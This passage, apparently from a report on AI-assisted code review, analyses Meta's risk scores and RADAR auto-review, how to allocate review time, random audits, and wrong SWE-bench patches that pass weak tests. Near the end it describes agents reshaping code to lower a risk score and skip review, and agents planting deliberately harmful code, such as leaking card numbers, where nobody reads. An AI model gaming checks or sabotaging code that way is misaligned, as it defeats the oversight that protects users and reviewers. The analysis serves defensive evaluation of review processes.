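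Zhong and colleagues found that an agent was reviewing its own work in 94% of the 928 conversations in which an AI reviewed AI-written code. A team can check how much such a review adds by collecting bugs that its current checks missed, running other reviewers on the original changes, and counting how many of those bugs each one finds. This test measures how well reviewers catch unintentional mistakes, and it would provide little evidence about a model that deliberately hides what it did. Meta treats its AI reviewer as only one of several checks that a change must pass to skip human review.

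## What human reviewers do with a flagged change

If a change fails those checks, or a model scores it as risky, a person has to look at it. Even a correct warning doesn't prevent a bug if the reviewer ignores it, or reads the change and misses the fault. In *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) deployed a bug prediction algorithm across Google that flagged files that had needed many bug fixes, giving recent fixes more weight. They found no identifiable change in how developers behaved.

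In a reply published by Boyter (2015), the person who wrote Google's original post about the tool said that developers didn't find the tool useful, even when they knew that a file was a hot spot for bugs. Bad predictions were probably not the main problem, because an earlier version of the method had done well when developers judged the code it picked out. The same person suggested using predictions in automated tools instead, for example to choose the tests most likely to fail and run them first.

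The warnings also gave people little to act on. A reviewer who learns that a file has a long history of bugs still doesn't know which line of the new change to suspect. The author can't clear the warning by improving the change, because the score depends on past fixes, and fixing another bug in the file would raise the score.

### Meta's trial of an extra reviewer

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) reports a five-week randomised trial at Meta. The trial covered 15,794 diffs that Meta's Diff Risk Score placed in the riskiest 5%. About half went through normal review. Each of the others got an extra reviewer, whom software chose for recent work with the same files and the same author.

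Authors who tried to land one of these diffs without approval from a recommended reviewer saw a warning. They could bypass it by giving a reason, such as an urgent fix, or clear it by adding a safe way to switch off the new code.

| Outcome | Difference from normal review |
|---|---|
| Diffs that ended below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Diffs abandoned by their authors | +13.09% |
| Diffs rejected by reviewers | No significant change |
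| Reviewers' comments | +6.18% |
| People commenting | +5.63% |
| Reviewers' active reading time | +0.97% |
| Time from submitting a diff to closing it | +0.45% |

These are relative differences, and Paraspatki and colleagues don't give the underlying shares. If 20% of the diffs in normal review ended below the threshold, the new process would have raised that share to about 22%, adding roughly 150 diffs.

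The process took very little extra time for one that adds a reviewer. But the number of people commenting rose by less than 6%, so most of the extra reviewers either wrote nothing or replaced someone who would otherwise have commented.

The trial's main weakness is that it measured success by the model's own score. An author can lower that score by removing a bug, but probably in other ways too. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) shows the advice that Meta's engineers see beside a risky diff, which includes writing a longer test plan and submitting smaller changes. The model's input includes the test plan, so a longer plan might lower the score without any change to the program. Splitting a diff into three might put each part below the threshold, although the same code would land.

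Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score may not mean fewer incidents. Their trial was also too small to settle the question. In Abreu and colleagues' data, just under 1% of the riskiest 5% of diffs caused a SEV. At that rate, each half of the trial would have had about 70 SEVs, and only a drop of about a third or more would have been distinguishable from chance.

The rise in abandoned diffs is also hard to interpret. Reviewers didn't reject more diffs, so programmers must have withdrawn their own, perhaps after reading the comments. Paraspatki and colleagues take this as a sign of caution. Some programmers may have dropped a dangerous change, while others may have given up on a useful one or resubmitted it as a new diff.

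Engineers complained that the extra reviewer was often not the best person to review the diff, so Meta built a new recommender and compared it with the old one on 5,372 diffs. The people it recommended wrote 9.94% more comments, and reviewers spent 10.79% more time reading. But neither the total number of comments nor the share of diffs that ended below the threshold changed significantly.

### How many bugs reviewers find

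A reviewer who takes a warning seriously may still miss the fault. It is hard to say how often this happens, because review records include the bugs people reported but not the ones they overlooked. Yang and colleagues' 1,000 changes can't be used to estimate the rate either, because the researchers chose them so that reviewers had caught exactly half of the bugs.

The older evidence isn't encouraging. *The End of Code Review* cites work at Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird, who found that most review comments concern style, small improvements and questions about intent. It also cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, and takes "bugs" in that title to mean deep mistakes in logic. These findings don't show what share of bugs reviewers catch, since reviewers may write few comments about bugs because most changes contain none. McIntosh and colleagues found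 a link between how much of a project's code people review and how many defects remain after release, but this may be because disciplined teams both review more and write better code.

A better test would be to plant known faults in realistic changes and count how many of them reviewers find. Without such counts, a team calculating what review is worth has to guess q, the chance that a reviewer spots a fault.

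Large changes almost certainly lower q. A reviewer with half an hour can spend 30 seconds on each line of a 60-line change, but only 3 seconds on each line of a 600-line one. This is a problem for risk-based review, because the changes with the highest risk scores tend to be long.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a study from November 2026, suggests that oversized changes and less thorough reviews are becoming more common. It combines 24 interviews with 2,590 survey responses from developers at a large software company. Nearly half of respondents (47%) said the changes they received were too large at least half the time. Some 60% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said less often. Asked how often they reviewed a change less thoroughly than they wanted to, 47% said more often now and 19% said less often. Each comparison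 relies on the memories of only about 240 to 320 people, so the results are better evidence of the trend's direction than of its size.

The order of the files may also matter. The study warns that directing people's attention can make them worse at finding defects on their own, and cites *First Come First Served*, a 2022 paper by Fregnan and colleagues on the effect of a file's position. If reviewers start at the top of the list and get tired as they go, a team could benefit from putting the riskiest file first, but the files at the bottom would then get even less attention.

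### Highlighting the risky lines

A tool can guide reviewers more precisely by highlighting the lines that made the model give a high score. Liu and colleagues did this at Meta with attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that control how much each input token contributes to what the model produces next. Meta's model outputs its prediction as a single token, so the researchers could look up how much weight each part of the diff had when the model produced that token. They combined the token weights into scores for lines, files, and hunks, which are the continuous blocks of changed code that a review tool displays.

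The test of the highlights used diffs that had caused outages. For each diff, an engineer, usually its author, marked the lines responsible, and three others checked the selection. An outage counted as covered if the highlights included at least one of those lines.

| Highlighted code | Outages covered | Share of changed lines to read |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 lines | 31% | 8% |
| Top 30 lines | 54% | 23% |
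| Top 2 hunks | 54% | 26% |
| Top 3 hunks | 64% | 38% |
| Top file | 50% | 42% |

Liu and colleagues prefer the top two hunks because scattered lines are hard to understand without the code around them. A reviewer who read only those hunks would skip about three quarters of the changed lines and miss almost half of the faults.

Even these results are uncertain. The researchers don't say how many outages they tested, but nearly all their percentages match a sample of 26 (14 out of 26, for example, is 53.85%). With a sample that small, the true coverage of the top two hunks could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%.

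They also don't compare their highlighted lines with randomly chosen ones. Their averages imply that a typical diff had about 132 changed lines. If three of those lines were at fault, 30 lines picked at random would include at least one of them 54% of the time, as often as the model's top 30. The model's top 10 would still do better than 10 random lines, at 31% against 21%.

Of the 55 pieces of feedback engineers gave on the highlights, 48 were negative, although people with a complaint are more likely to write in. Engineers objected to highlights on test files, automatically generated code and routine patterns. A more basic problem with attention weights is that a line can get a high weight because it lowered the model's estimate of the change's risk.

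Nobody has measured whether these highlights help reviewers find more bugs. Suppose that reviewers normally spot half of the faults. With highlights, they might spot 70% of the faults in the marked code but only 30% of those elsewhere, because they read the rest less carefully. If the highlights cover 54% of the faults, the reviewers would find

0.54 × 0.70 + 0.46 × 0.30 = 52%

of them, which is hardly an improvement. They would save time, though, and could spend it on other changes. Accurate highlights can do better, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found when they marked the code that people were likely to edit.

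Developers do want this kind of help. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, asked 17 practitioners what made AI-written changes hard to review, and then had them vote on which problems were dangerous. Problems of trust got 12 of the 17 votes. Some of the participants then helped to design a tool that shows the risk of each file and each line. In a follow-up survey, 63% of 43 respondents expected it to reduce their review effort, but they had only watched an animated demonstration. (The researchers had to throw out another 54 responses because they appeared to come from language models.)

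*Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), an account of the same study by JetBrains, which co-ran it, explains why trust is such a problem. A reviewer usually knows how experienced a colleague is and which parts of the code they tend to rush, and can ask them about anything odd. An AI's code looks equally confident throughout. One developer interviewed for *Level Up!* therefore reviews every pull request as closely as they would an intern's.

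### The case for ending routine human review

If reviewers miss many bugs and highlights don't yet help much, should people read routine changes at all? Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* that they shouldn't.

Monperrus argues that agents can now serve all the goals of review, such as finding defects, enforcing standards and spreading knowledge, at lower cost. In this view, having agents write code while people review it combines the disadvantages of both. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing a subtle error that a reader is unlikely to notice, so the reviewer approves the change because it looks right and the tests pass. The review queue also grows as coding gets faster. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and that share stays the same while the number of bugs that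 only a human would catch shrinks.

Monperrus's proposal is less radical than the paper's title suggests, because it would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. People would also step in when the reviewing agents are uncertain. A team that adopted this plan would still have to decide which changes are high-risk, so it would depend on risk ranking as much as a team that reviews by risk today.

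Some of the supporting evidence is weak. Monperrus supports the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code by citing Czerwonka and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2015, years before coding agents existed. Monperrus also lists the comparison of human and AI detection rates as an open question, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the drawbacks of human review of routine changes already outweigh its benefits.

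Newer results support the argument, at least for bugs. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5 missed only about 20% of the bugs that humans caught. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 30 of the 50 defective ones are among the riskiest 200. Suppose an AI reviews every change first, and people would spot half of the bugs in whatever they read. The last two columns count only the bugs that the AI missed.

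| What people read | Defective changes | Extra bugs they catch | Changes read per extra bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 200 | 30 | 3 | 67 |
| Other 800 | 20 | 2 | 400 |

If people spot only a fifth of the bugs, they have to read about 167 of the risky changes, or 1,000 of the others, to find each extra bug. Few teams would think ordinary bugs worth that much time. The calculation assumes that the AI misses the same share of bugs in both groups, and it leaves out the other purposes of review.

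### How much agents' code people review now

In popular open-source projects, most pull requests by AI agents already have no recorded human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests by agents had no recorded review by anyone, human or AI, and another 22.7% had reviews only from AI, so 84% had no recorded human review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues took the 61.4% figure from this paper but reported it as the share without a recorded human review, which leaves out the pull requests reviewed only by AI.

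When Duma and colleagues compared agents' and humans' pull requests within the same projects, they found that people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans', so the 84% doesn't show that people neglect agents' code in particular. The 84% is much higher because it also covers many projects outside that comparison.

About 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Many of the remaining comments were little more than "thanks" or "looks good to me".

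Duma and colleagues point out that somebody may read a change and approve it without commenting, and they count such changes as unreviewed. The share of agents' pull requests that nobody read must therefore be below 84%, but these records can't show how far below.

### What teams would lose besides bug-finding

The developers in *Level Up!* agree with much of Monperrus's diagnosis. Some said that colleagues approve pull requests as a formality, and 56% of respondents found review more draining than before, while 24% disagreed. 49% said that authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before AI, and 26% said less often.

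AI review hasn't solved the problem of volume for them. Most respondents who used it said it made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), but users reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than non-users, probably because people with long queues turn to AI for help. This isn't a fair test of Monperrus's plan, because people at this company were still expected to review the code themselves.

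The study more strongly challenges the idea that people can make their contribution outside code review. Monperrus argues that teams should settle architecture in design documents before anyone writes the code. But 44% of respondents said authors now discuss design with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed. Agents make it so easy to try out a design that the first discussion of it often happens in the review. Reviewers are adapting, with 71% saying they now focus more on things such as design and intent, and 56% saying they spend more effort checking whether a change addresses the right problem. An AI reviewer can check code against a stated goal, but it may have no information showing that the team no longer wants the feature.

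When asked what helps most, 27% of respondents put authors reviewing their own code, with AI or by hand, among their top two choices, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. Only 8% chose better tools or processes for deciding which pull requests need review first, though few had seen these in use. Some developers already do part of this work themselves; 36% said they judge the risk of a pull request to decide how much attention to give it.

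Review also teaches people, although this seems to be weakening. Most respondents (62%) said their reviews feel less like mentoring than before, and one interviewee felt like a go-between for the author's AI. Opinions were split on whether review has become less useful for keeping up with the code. One developer was reluctant to automate reviews because they were "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

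Monperrus would replace this with explanations that agents write on demand, and with pair programming and mentoring to preserve the conversations that review used to provide. An explanation on demand helps only someone who thinks to ask for it, and pair programming and mentoring take up working hours that ending review was supposed to save. Teams would also need enough people who know the code to review the high-risk changes. Chen and Stratton found that people who already knew the code did most of the reviews, and some of them presumably learned it by reading routine changes.

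## Choosing which changes skip human review

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the average project merged 34.5% of its agent-written pull requests and 30.5% of its human-written ones without human review. A team that can't review every change can choose which ones to skip, but a risk score alone is a poor basis for that choice.

### The value of a minute of review

Four numbers determine how much a team gains by having someone read a change:

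- p, the chance that the change has a defect
- d, the chance that the reviewer finds the defect if there is one (earlier sections called this q and assumed it was the same for every change)
- h, the harm the team avoids by finding it before the merge
- c, the cost of reading the change, for example in minutes

On average, reading the change prevents p × d × h of harm, so the value of each minute is

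value per minute = p × d × h / c.

Suppose a team reads change A, worth €1 a minute, and skips change B, worth €30 a minute. Moving ten minutes from A to B would lose €10 and gain €300. A swap like this is possible whenever an unread change has a higher ratio than one the team reads, so the best plan is to start with the highest ratio and work down until the time runs out. (The next change in line may not fit into the remaining minutes, but this costs the team at most the value of that one change.)

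The same rule appears in search theory. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a search for an object hidden in one of several boxes, where some boxes take longer to search and a search can miss the object. The searcher minimizes the average time to find it by always picking the box with the highest chance of success per minute. Blackwell and Black proved this independently in the 1960s. Black plotted the chance of having found the object against the time spent. Each search adds a line segment whose slope is that search's chance of success divided by its duration. The average search time is the area above the line plus an amount that doesn't depend on the order, so it is smallest when the steepest segments come first. The rule for code review also includes h, because bugs do different amounts of harm.

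The order can be very different from a ranking by risk. These numbers for the online shop are invented:

| Change | p | d | h | c | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-line edit to the login check | 2% | 0.5 | €50,000 | 10 min | €50.00 |
| New rounding rule for payments | 5% | 0.6 | €20,000 | 20 min | €30.00 |
| Large refactoring | 30% | 0.2 | €2,000 | 90 min | €1.33 |
| New chart in the reporting tool | 20% | 0.5 | €200 | 30 min | €0.67 |
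| Corrected help text | 1% | 0.9 | €50 | 2 min | €0.23 |

If the team has two hours and reads in order of p, it will read the refactoring and the chart, and prevent €140 of harm on average. If it reads in order of value per minute, it will read the login edit, the payment rule and the refactoring, and prevent €1,220. An effort-aware model, which ranks by risk per minute, would put the login edit last.

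Reviewers can also use the rule to decide where to stop. If a reviewer's time costs €1 a minute, the chart and the help text aren't worth reading for bugs, although the chart is the second most likely to have one. Herbold's lower limit on the cost of a bug comes from the same comparison, averaged over all the code a model flags.

A second review of one change can prevent more harm than a first review of another. If one person reads the payment rule and finds nothing, the chance that it has a bug falls from 5% to about 2%. A second reader would still prevent about €12 of harm a minute, nine times as much as someone reading the refactoring for the first time. This estimate assumes, as Lidbetter's model does, that the two readers' misses are unrelated, so the real benefit is probably lower.

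### Estimating the four numbers

A team can use a risk score to estimate p, the chance that a change contains a defect, once it has recalibrated the score to its own defect rate. If an AI reviewer has already checked the change, p should be the chance that a defect remains after that check.

A team can measure d by planting bugs. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports a test that planted 65 defects in copies of the pipeline's software and made 69 harmless changes as controls. Each version went through automated checks and a code review by an AI agent. The agent rejected 46 of the defective versions, and in 44 of those cases its stated reason named the planted defect. Without the controls or a check of the reasons, a reviewer that rejected everything would seem perfect. Controls are hard to keep free of real flaws,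 however. In the paper's comparison of eight models, most of the objections in the 113 false rejections pointed to real weaknesses in the controls' code or tests. A team could run this test on human reviewers too, as long as it removed the planted bugs before the merge.

To estimate c, a team could start with a prediction of review effort like the one by Dao and colleagues. The estimate should include time spent on follow-up, since some agents abandon a pull request after a reviewer comments on it.

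Harm is the hardest to estimate. Herbold contrasts bugs with fraud, where the loss from a missed case is the amount of the transaction. But rough levels of harm may be enough to rank changes. Abreu and colleagues report that Meta already classifies its most important services by how critical they are and tags the code that runs in them. Even if a login bug did only one-thirtieth of the harm the team expects, the login edit in the table would still rank above the refactoring.

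### The arithmetic of rare incidents

Severe failures are so rare that even a good model's warnings are nearly all false alarms. Adams and colleagues illustrate the aim of Meta's Diff Risk Score with a model that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 changes would cause an incident:

| | Changes | Harmful changes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 60 | 1 in 167 |
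| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 1 in 2,250 |

A reviewer who reads only flagged changes will see 166 harmless ones for every harmful one. Meanwhile, 40 harmful changes pass without a flag.

Skipping review of the unflagged changes adds fewer than 40 incidents, because reviewers would have missed some of the harmful changes anyway. Suppose reviewers spot half of the harmful changes they read, and each change takes 15 minutes to read. Reading the flagged changes takes 2,500 hours and prevents 30 incidents, or about 83 hours per incident. Reading the rest takes 22,500 hours and prevents another 20, or 1,125 hours per incident. If the damage from an average incident equals the cost of 500 hours of work, the team should read the flagged changes and skip the others. If the damage is ten times that, even the safest 90% of changes are worth reading.

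This result depends heavily on d. If reviewers spot only 5% of the harmful changes, preventing one incident among the unflagged changes takes 11,250 hours of review. Unflagged changes also tend to be shorter, so they take less time to read. The team therefore needs to know what its reviewers would have caught in the changes it skips, and a risk score doesn't measure that.

### RADAR's gates

Meta uses a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to merge changes without human review. A diff must pass a series of gates, and it goes to a human reviewer if it fails any of them.

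The gates depend on where a diff comes from. Codemods are programs that make the same kind of edit in many places. If a codemod follows fixed rules, people approve the rules once, and its diffs need no individual AI review or risk score. RADAR checks each diff from codemods that use a language model, because their output can vary. It also checks each diff from RACER, a Meta coding agent that uses prepared prompts called "runbooks" for jobs such as removing dead code. At the time of the study, RACER was landing about 3,000 diffs a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

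Over the previous 60 days, each runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and landed a minimum number of diffs. Meta also limits how many diffs each runbook can land in a day, with limits ranging from 10 to 2,000, and permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive code.

The next gate is the Diff Risk Score. At a threshold of P20, only the 20% of diffs with the lowest scores can pass.

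| Source | Approval needed beforehand | Usual risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | People approve the rules | None |
| Codemod using a language model | People review its configuration | P20 |
| RACER runbook | Clean 60-day record | P20, or P50 for runbooks on an approved list |
| Human author | Suitable role and an on-call team | P5 |

Groups within Meta can set their own risk thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for automated diffs so far that the risk score has practically no effect, so the group relies more on the AI reviewer.

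The AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each edit into categories. Safe categories include formatting, documentation, added tests and refactoring that doesn't change what the program does. Warning signs include bugs, security holes and code that would take a lot of effort to review. The reviewer accepts a diff only if every edit is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Stated confidence was a weak signal in the experiments on AI-written code described earlier, so the categories may matter more than the confidence score.

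Fixed checks exclude open-source code, code covered by US financial reporting law and anything that requires an additional review. For human-written diffs, the automated tests must also be in an acceptable state.

Approved diffs from automated sources wait before landing, and a person can still reject them during the delay. Human authors whose diffs pass can land them immediately and have a colleague review them afterwards. If a diff also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it.

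RADAR relies mostly on p and deals with h by excluding some kinds of code entirely. It sends diffs with high c, meaning those that are hard to review, to people, while the allocation rule gives them lower priority if everything else is equal. RADAR's approach can still be sensible, since complicated changes are also more likely to contain bugs that an AI reviewer would miss.

If Meta recalculates the percentiles from recent diffs, half of all diffs will always meet a P50 threshold, even if the agents start writing buggier code. In that case, a limit on the estimated probability of an incident would let fewer diffs skip review.

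### How much a clean record proves

Factories have long used track records to reduce inspection. Harold Dodge introduced the method, called skip-lot sampling, in 1955, according to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990). In the common version, a factory tests every batch until a certain number have passed in a row. It then tests each batch with a fixed probability, such as 10%, until one fails, when it goes back to testing every batch.

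*Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling* (Boarnet and Powell, 2025) simulated this for ammunition production. The table shows the results when the factory tested only 10% of batches after six passes.

| Quality of the batches | Reduction in testing | Bad batches accepted when testing all | Bad batches accepted when skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and good | 87% | None produced | None produced |
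| Drifting over time, with some noise | 37% | 16% | 20% |
| Erratic | 70% | 30% | 80% |

Skipping worked well when quality was steady and caused little harm when it drifted. When quality was erratic, the factory accepted most of the bad batches, because six good batches were little evidence that the seventh was good. Boarnet and Powell's own method gives old results less weight, so the chance of a test rises as the factory skips more batches. With drifting quality and a cautious setting, this method accepted only 17% of the bad batches while skipping 23% of the tests, but it also failed when quality was erratic.

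A runbook's quality may be fairly steady until its prompt or model changes, so a team could start a new record for each version. The team could also keep reading a random share of the diffs, as skip-lot sampling requires. Adams and colleagues don't describe random human checks.

A clean record also needs to be long. If none of n diffs caused an incident, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. In Abreu and colleagues' data, about one diff in 594 caused a severe incident. A runbook with that rate would have a 71% chance of landing 200 diffs without causing one. Showing that a runbook is safer than average would take about 1,800 diffs without an incident. Some of Meta's busiest runbooks could reach that number in a day or two, but a small one might never reach it. Reverts and rejections are more common than incidents, so they are better evidence about a runbook with a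 short record.

### RADAR's results

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs by the time of the study and landed 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the landed diffs had a third of the revert rate of other diffs and a fiftieth of the incident rate.

RADAR picks out diffs that are unlikely to cause trouble, so we would expect low rates whether or not people read them. These ratios therefore don't show that skipping human review is safe. On the 2024 regression's figures, the safer half of diffs caused less than a fifth as many severe incidents as the riskier half. That gap came from sorting the diffs, since Meta's process already included peer review at the time.

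A rate of one fiftieth is about nine times lower still. RADAR's other gates could easily account for this, since they are more likely to pass edits such as formatting and dead code removal, which can hardly cause an incident. The AI reviewer may also have caught real bugs. But we can't tell from the ratio what human review would have added. Suppose people had read all these diffs and the incident rate had been one hundredth of the rate elsewhere. Skipping review would then have doubled the number of incidents, and the reported ratio would still be one fiftieth.

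The ratios may also make RADAR look slightly safer than it is. Adams and colleagues give them "out of RADAR reviewed diffs", which includes about 204,000 diffs that RADAR didn't land. Any of those that never landed couldn't have caused an incident. Counting only the diffs that RADAR landed would change the ratios to about one half for reverts and one thirty-first for incidents. People presumably landed some of the others after reviewing them, so the correct ratios are somewhere between these and the published ones.

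According to a footnote in the paper, experts went through all the incidents and, as far as we can tell from the wording, concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This addresses the right question, but the experts were judging in hindsight, and Adams and colleagues don't say how many incidents there were. The evidence also doesn't cover bugs that never caused an incident.

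During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50. Adams and colleagues say this let more diffs through without making the results less safe, but they report only overall revert and incident rates, not separate rates for before and after the change. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figures whether the new threshold raised the incident rate among approved diffs.

The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the researchers may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, which would be a reduction of about 77%. They report a 35% reduction in the median time a diff spends waiting for and undergoing review. Both figures compare RADAR's diffs with human-reviewed ones, which were probably harder to review.

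Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign diffs to RADAR at random. They make a convincing case that a large company can automate a lot of review without an obvious disaster, but they don't measure how many bugs human reviewers would have found.

### A randomised comparison

To measure this, a company could randomly select half of the changes that its system has approved to skip review and have a human review them anyway. The two groups would be equally risky on average, so any difference in later bugs would come from the review.

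The company should keep every change in its original group for the analysis, even if the author abandons it after a reviewer's comment. Otherwise, the changes that review stopped would disappear from the results. It should also look equally hard for bugs in both groups, and the people tracing the bugs shouldn't know which changes had a reviewer.

Severe incidents are so rare that a trial would have to be very large to show whether human review reduces them. If they are a fiftieth as common among RADAR's diffs as in the 2024 data, about one diff in 30,000 causes a severe incident. If human review halved that rate, Meta would need about 1.4 million diffs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 diffs a day and approves about 60%, so the trial would take about six months even at that peak rate.

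Ordinary bugs are much easier to study. If 2% of skipped changes have a bug that is later found, and review would reduce this to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 changes in each group. Meta has already randomised the review of its riskiest diffs (see the previous section), so a trial on its safest ones should be practical.

### Auditing the changes nobody read

A smaller company can estimate what it misses with a random audit of the skipped changes. To estimate a defect rate r to within a margin of e, with 95% confidence, the audit needs about

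n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / e²

changes. If the team expects about 2% of the skipped changes to be defective and wants to be within one percentage point, it needs about 750. At 15 minutes each, this takes about 190 hours.

Suppose a team reviews 10,000 flagged changes, finds 1,000 defects, and skips another 90,000 changes. It then audits 750 of the skipped changes and finds that 15, or 2%, are defective. Auditing all 90,000 the same way should find about 1,800 defective changes. If the auditors catch only half of the bugs planted to test them, the true number is nearer 3,600.

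Lawyers also have to decide what can skip human review when software ranks documents for a court case. They leave the lowest-ranked documents unread and call the share of those that are relevant "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points.

A small margin of error can still leave a lot of uncertainty about what share of the defects the review found. In the team's audit, 15 defective changes out of 750 is compatible with a true rate between about 1.1% and 3.3%, or between 1,000 and 3,000 defective changes in the pile. The 1,000 defects the team found could therefore be between a quarter and a half of those it could have found by reading everything. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns lawyers that even a sample of 2,400 gives only a coarse estimate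 of the share found, so it may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

Audits are also of little use for measuring rare incidents. In the earlier example, one unflagged change in 2,250 was harmful, so a sample of 750 would probably contain no harmful changes. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 2,250, auditors would have to read about 6,750 changes without finding a harmful one, and be sure they would recognise one if they saw it.

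A team can make better use of its audit hours by checking some kinds of change more often than others. It might read 10% of the payment changes that skipped review and 1% of the help text changes. To estimate the total number of defective changes that skipped review, it would count each defective payment change it finds as 10 and each defective help text change as 100. This makes the estimate more precise for payments, where a missed bug does the most harm, and less precise for help texts.

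The auditors shouldn't know that the system has cleared a change, since they might read it less carefully. The team can mix audited changes into the normal review queue, along with a few planted bugs to measure how many the reviewers catch. The audits may deter deliberate sabotage, and they also produce labels for code that people otherwise wouldn't read. Training on those labels helps keep the ranking from reinforcing its own earlier choices.

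### Reviewing a specification instead of the code

People could also skip reading some code if it has a machine-checked proof. Such a proof shows that the code meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, for every possible input. The reviewer can then read the specification instead of the code, which can take much less time. If an agent later rewrites the code, the reviewer doesn't have to start again as long as the new version is also proved to meet the specification. RADAR handles fixed-rule codemods similarly, with people approving one set of rules instead of thousands of diffs.

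The specification can be wrong or incomplete, though. If the online shop specifies that orders above 50 euros ship free, a proof will confirm that Carla's faulty line meets the specification. If the specification requires only that the shipping charge never be negative, code that charges every customer 100 euros will also pass.

*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) tested this problem on 12 small programming tasks. For each task, the researchers prepared a sound proof package and a deliberately flawed one. Some flawed packages had a specification that required too little of the result, and others had a proof that didn't match the source code. The proof checker accepted all 24 packages, including the 12 flawed ones.

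An AI auditor then looked for the flaws. It found 10 of the 12 on the first attempt. Its first attempts at the other two failed without producing a report, but it found those flaws after retries. It accepted all 12 sound packages. The results are encouraging, but the tasks were tiny, and a person needed only about five minutes to check each pair. The specification for a payment system would be much longer, and a reviewer would have to know how the business works to notice a missing requirement.

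*The End of Code Review* expects developers to spend more of their time writing requirements precisely enough for agents to follow. It proposes that agents approve merges using test coverage, security scans and a record of their reasoning. A proof would be stronger evidence than any of these, but only for the properties that somebody had written down.

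## Subtly wrong code and deliberately harmful code

Tests, like proofs, cover only what somebody thought to check. Faulty code can pass them when an agent makes an honest mistake that no test covers, keeps rewriting the code until it passes, right or not, or writes harmful code on purpose. Each of these cases violates a different assumption of defect prediction.

| Kind of code | Example from the online shop | Assumption that fails |
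|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake that passes the tests | An agent writes `> 50` and tests orders of 49 and 51 euros | New faults resemble the ones people found and recorded in the past |
| Code shaped to pass a check | An agent rewrites a payment change until its risk score is low enough to skip review | The score doesn't affect the code it measures |
| Deliberate harm | An agent puts code that leaks card numbers where nobody is likely to look | Faults are accidents, so they don't move to wherever people aren't reading |

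### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Most of the evidence on honest mistakes comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch (a change meant to fix the problem), which counts as a success if it passes the project's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed along with their own fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on patches that had passed, and 7.8% of the patches failed.

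The researchers then generated new tests and, for 29.6% of the patches that had passed, found inputs on which the agent's patch and the developers' patch behaved differently. A patch can differ from the developers' and still be correct, because a bug report can allow several reasonable fixes. The researchers read the patches that differed and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong, which is about 8% of all the patches that had passed. Altogether, the weak tests had raised the agents' reported success rates by 6.2 percentage points.

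*UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write extra tests for the same benchmark. It found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as successes. If a test suite misses a mistake, it will miss it every time an agent makes it, so adding one good test can stop many wrong patches.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of some of these projects whether they would accept patches that had passed. They would have turned down about half. That figure overstates the share of wrong code, because maintainers also reject patches that work but are badly written. All three studies used agents from 2025 or earlier, and current agents probably make fewer of these mistakes.

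A patch can also pass because the agent found the answer instead of working it out. NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls this solution contamination and gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark. Such a patch may be correct, but we learn little from it about how the agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Wrong patches that pass the tests are hard for a risk model to learn from because people find them late or never. Suppose that 60 of an agent's 1,000 changes are faulty, 40 conspicuously and 20 subtly. If people find 90% of the conspicuous faults within the 90-day waiting time but only 20% of the subtle ones, the training data will contain 36 conspicuous faults and 4 subtle ones, with the other 16 subtle faults labelled clean. Subtle faults will then be a tenth of the labelled faults, although they are a third of all faults.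 A model trained on these data will mostly learn to recognise conspicuous faults, many of which better tests would have caught anyway.

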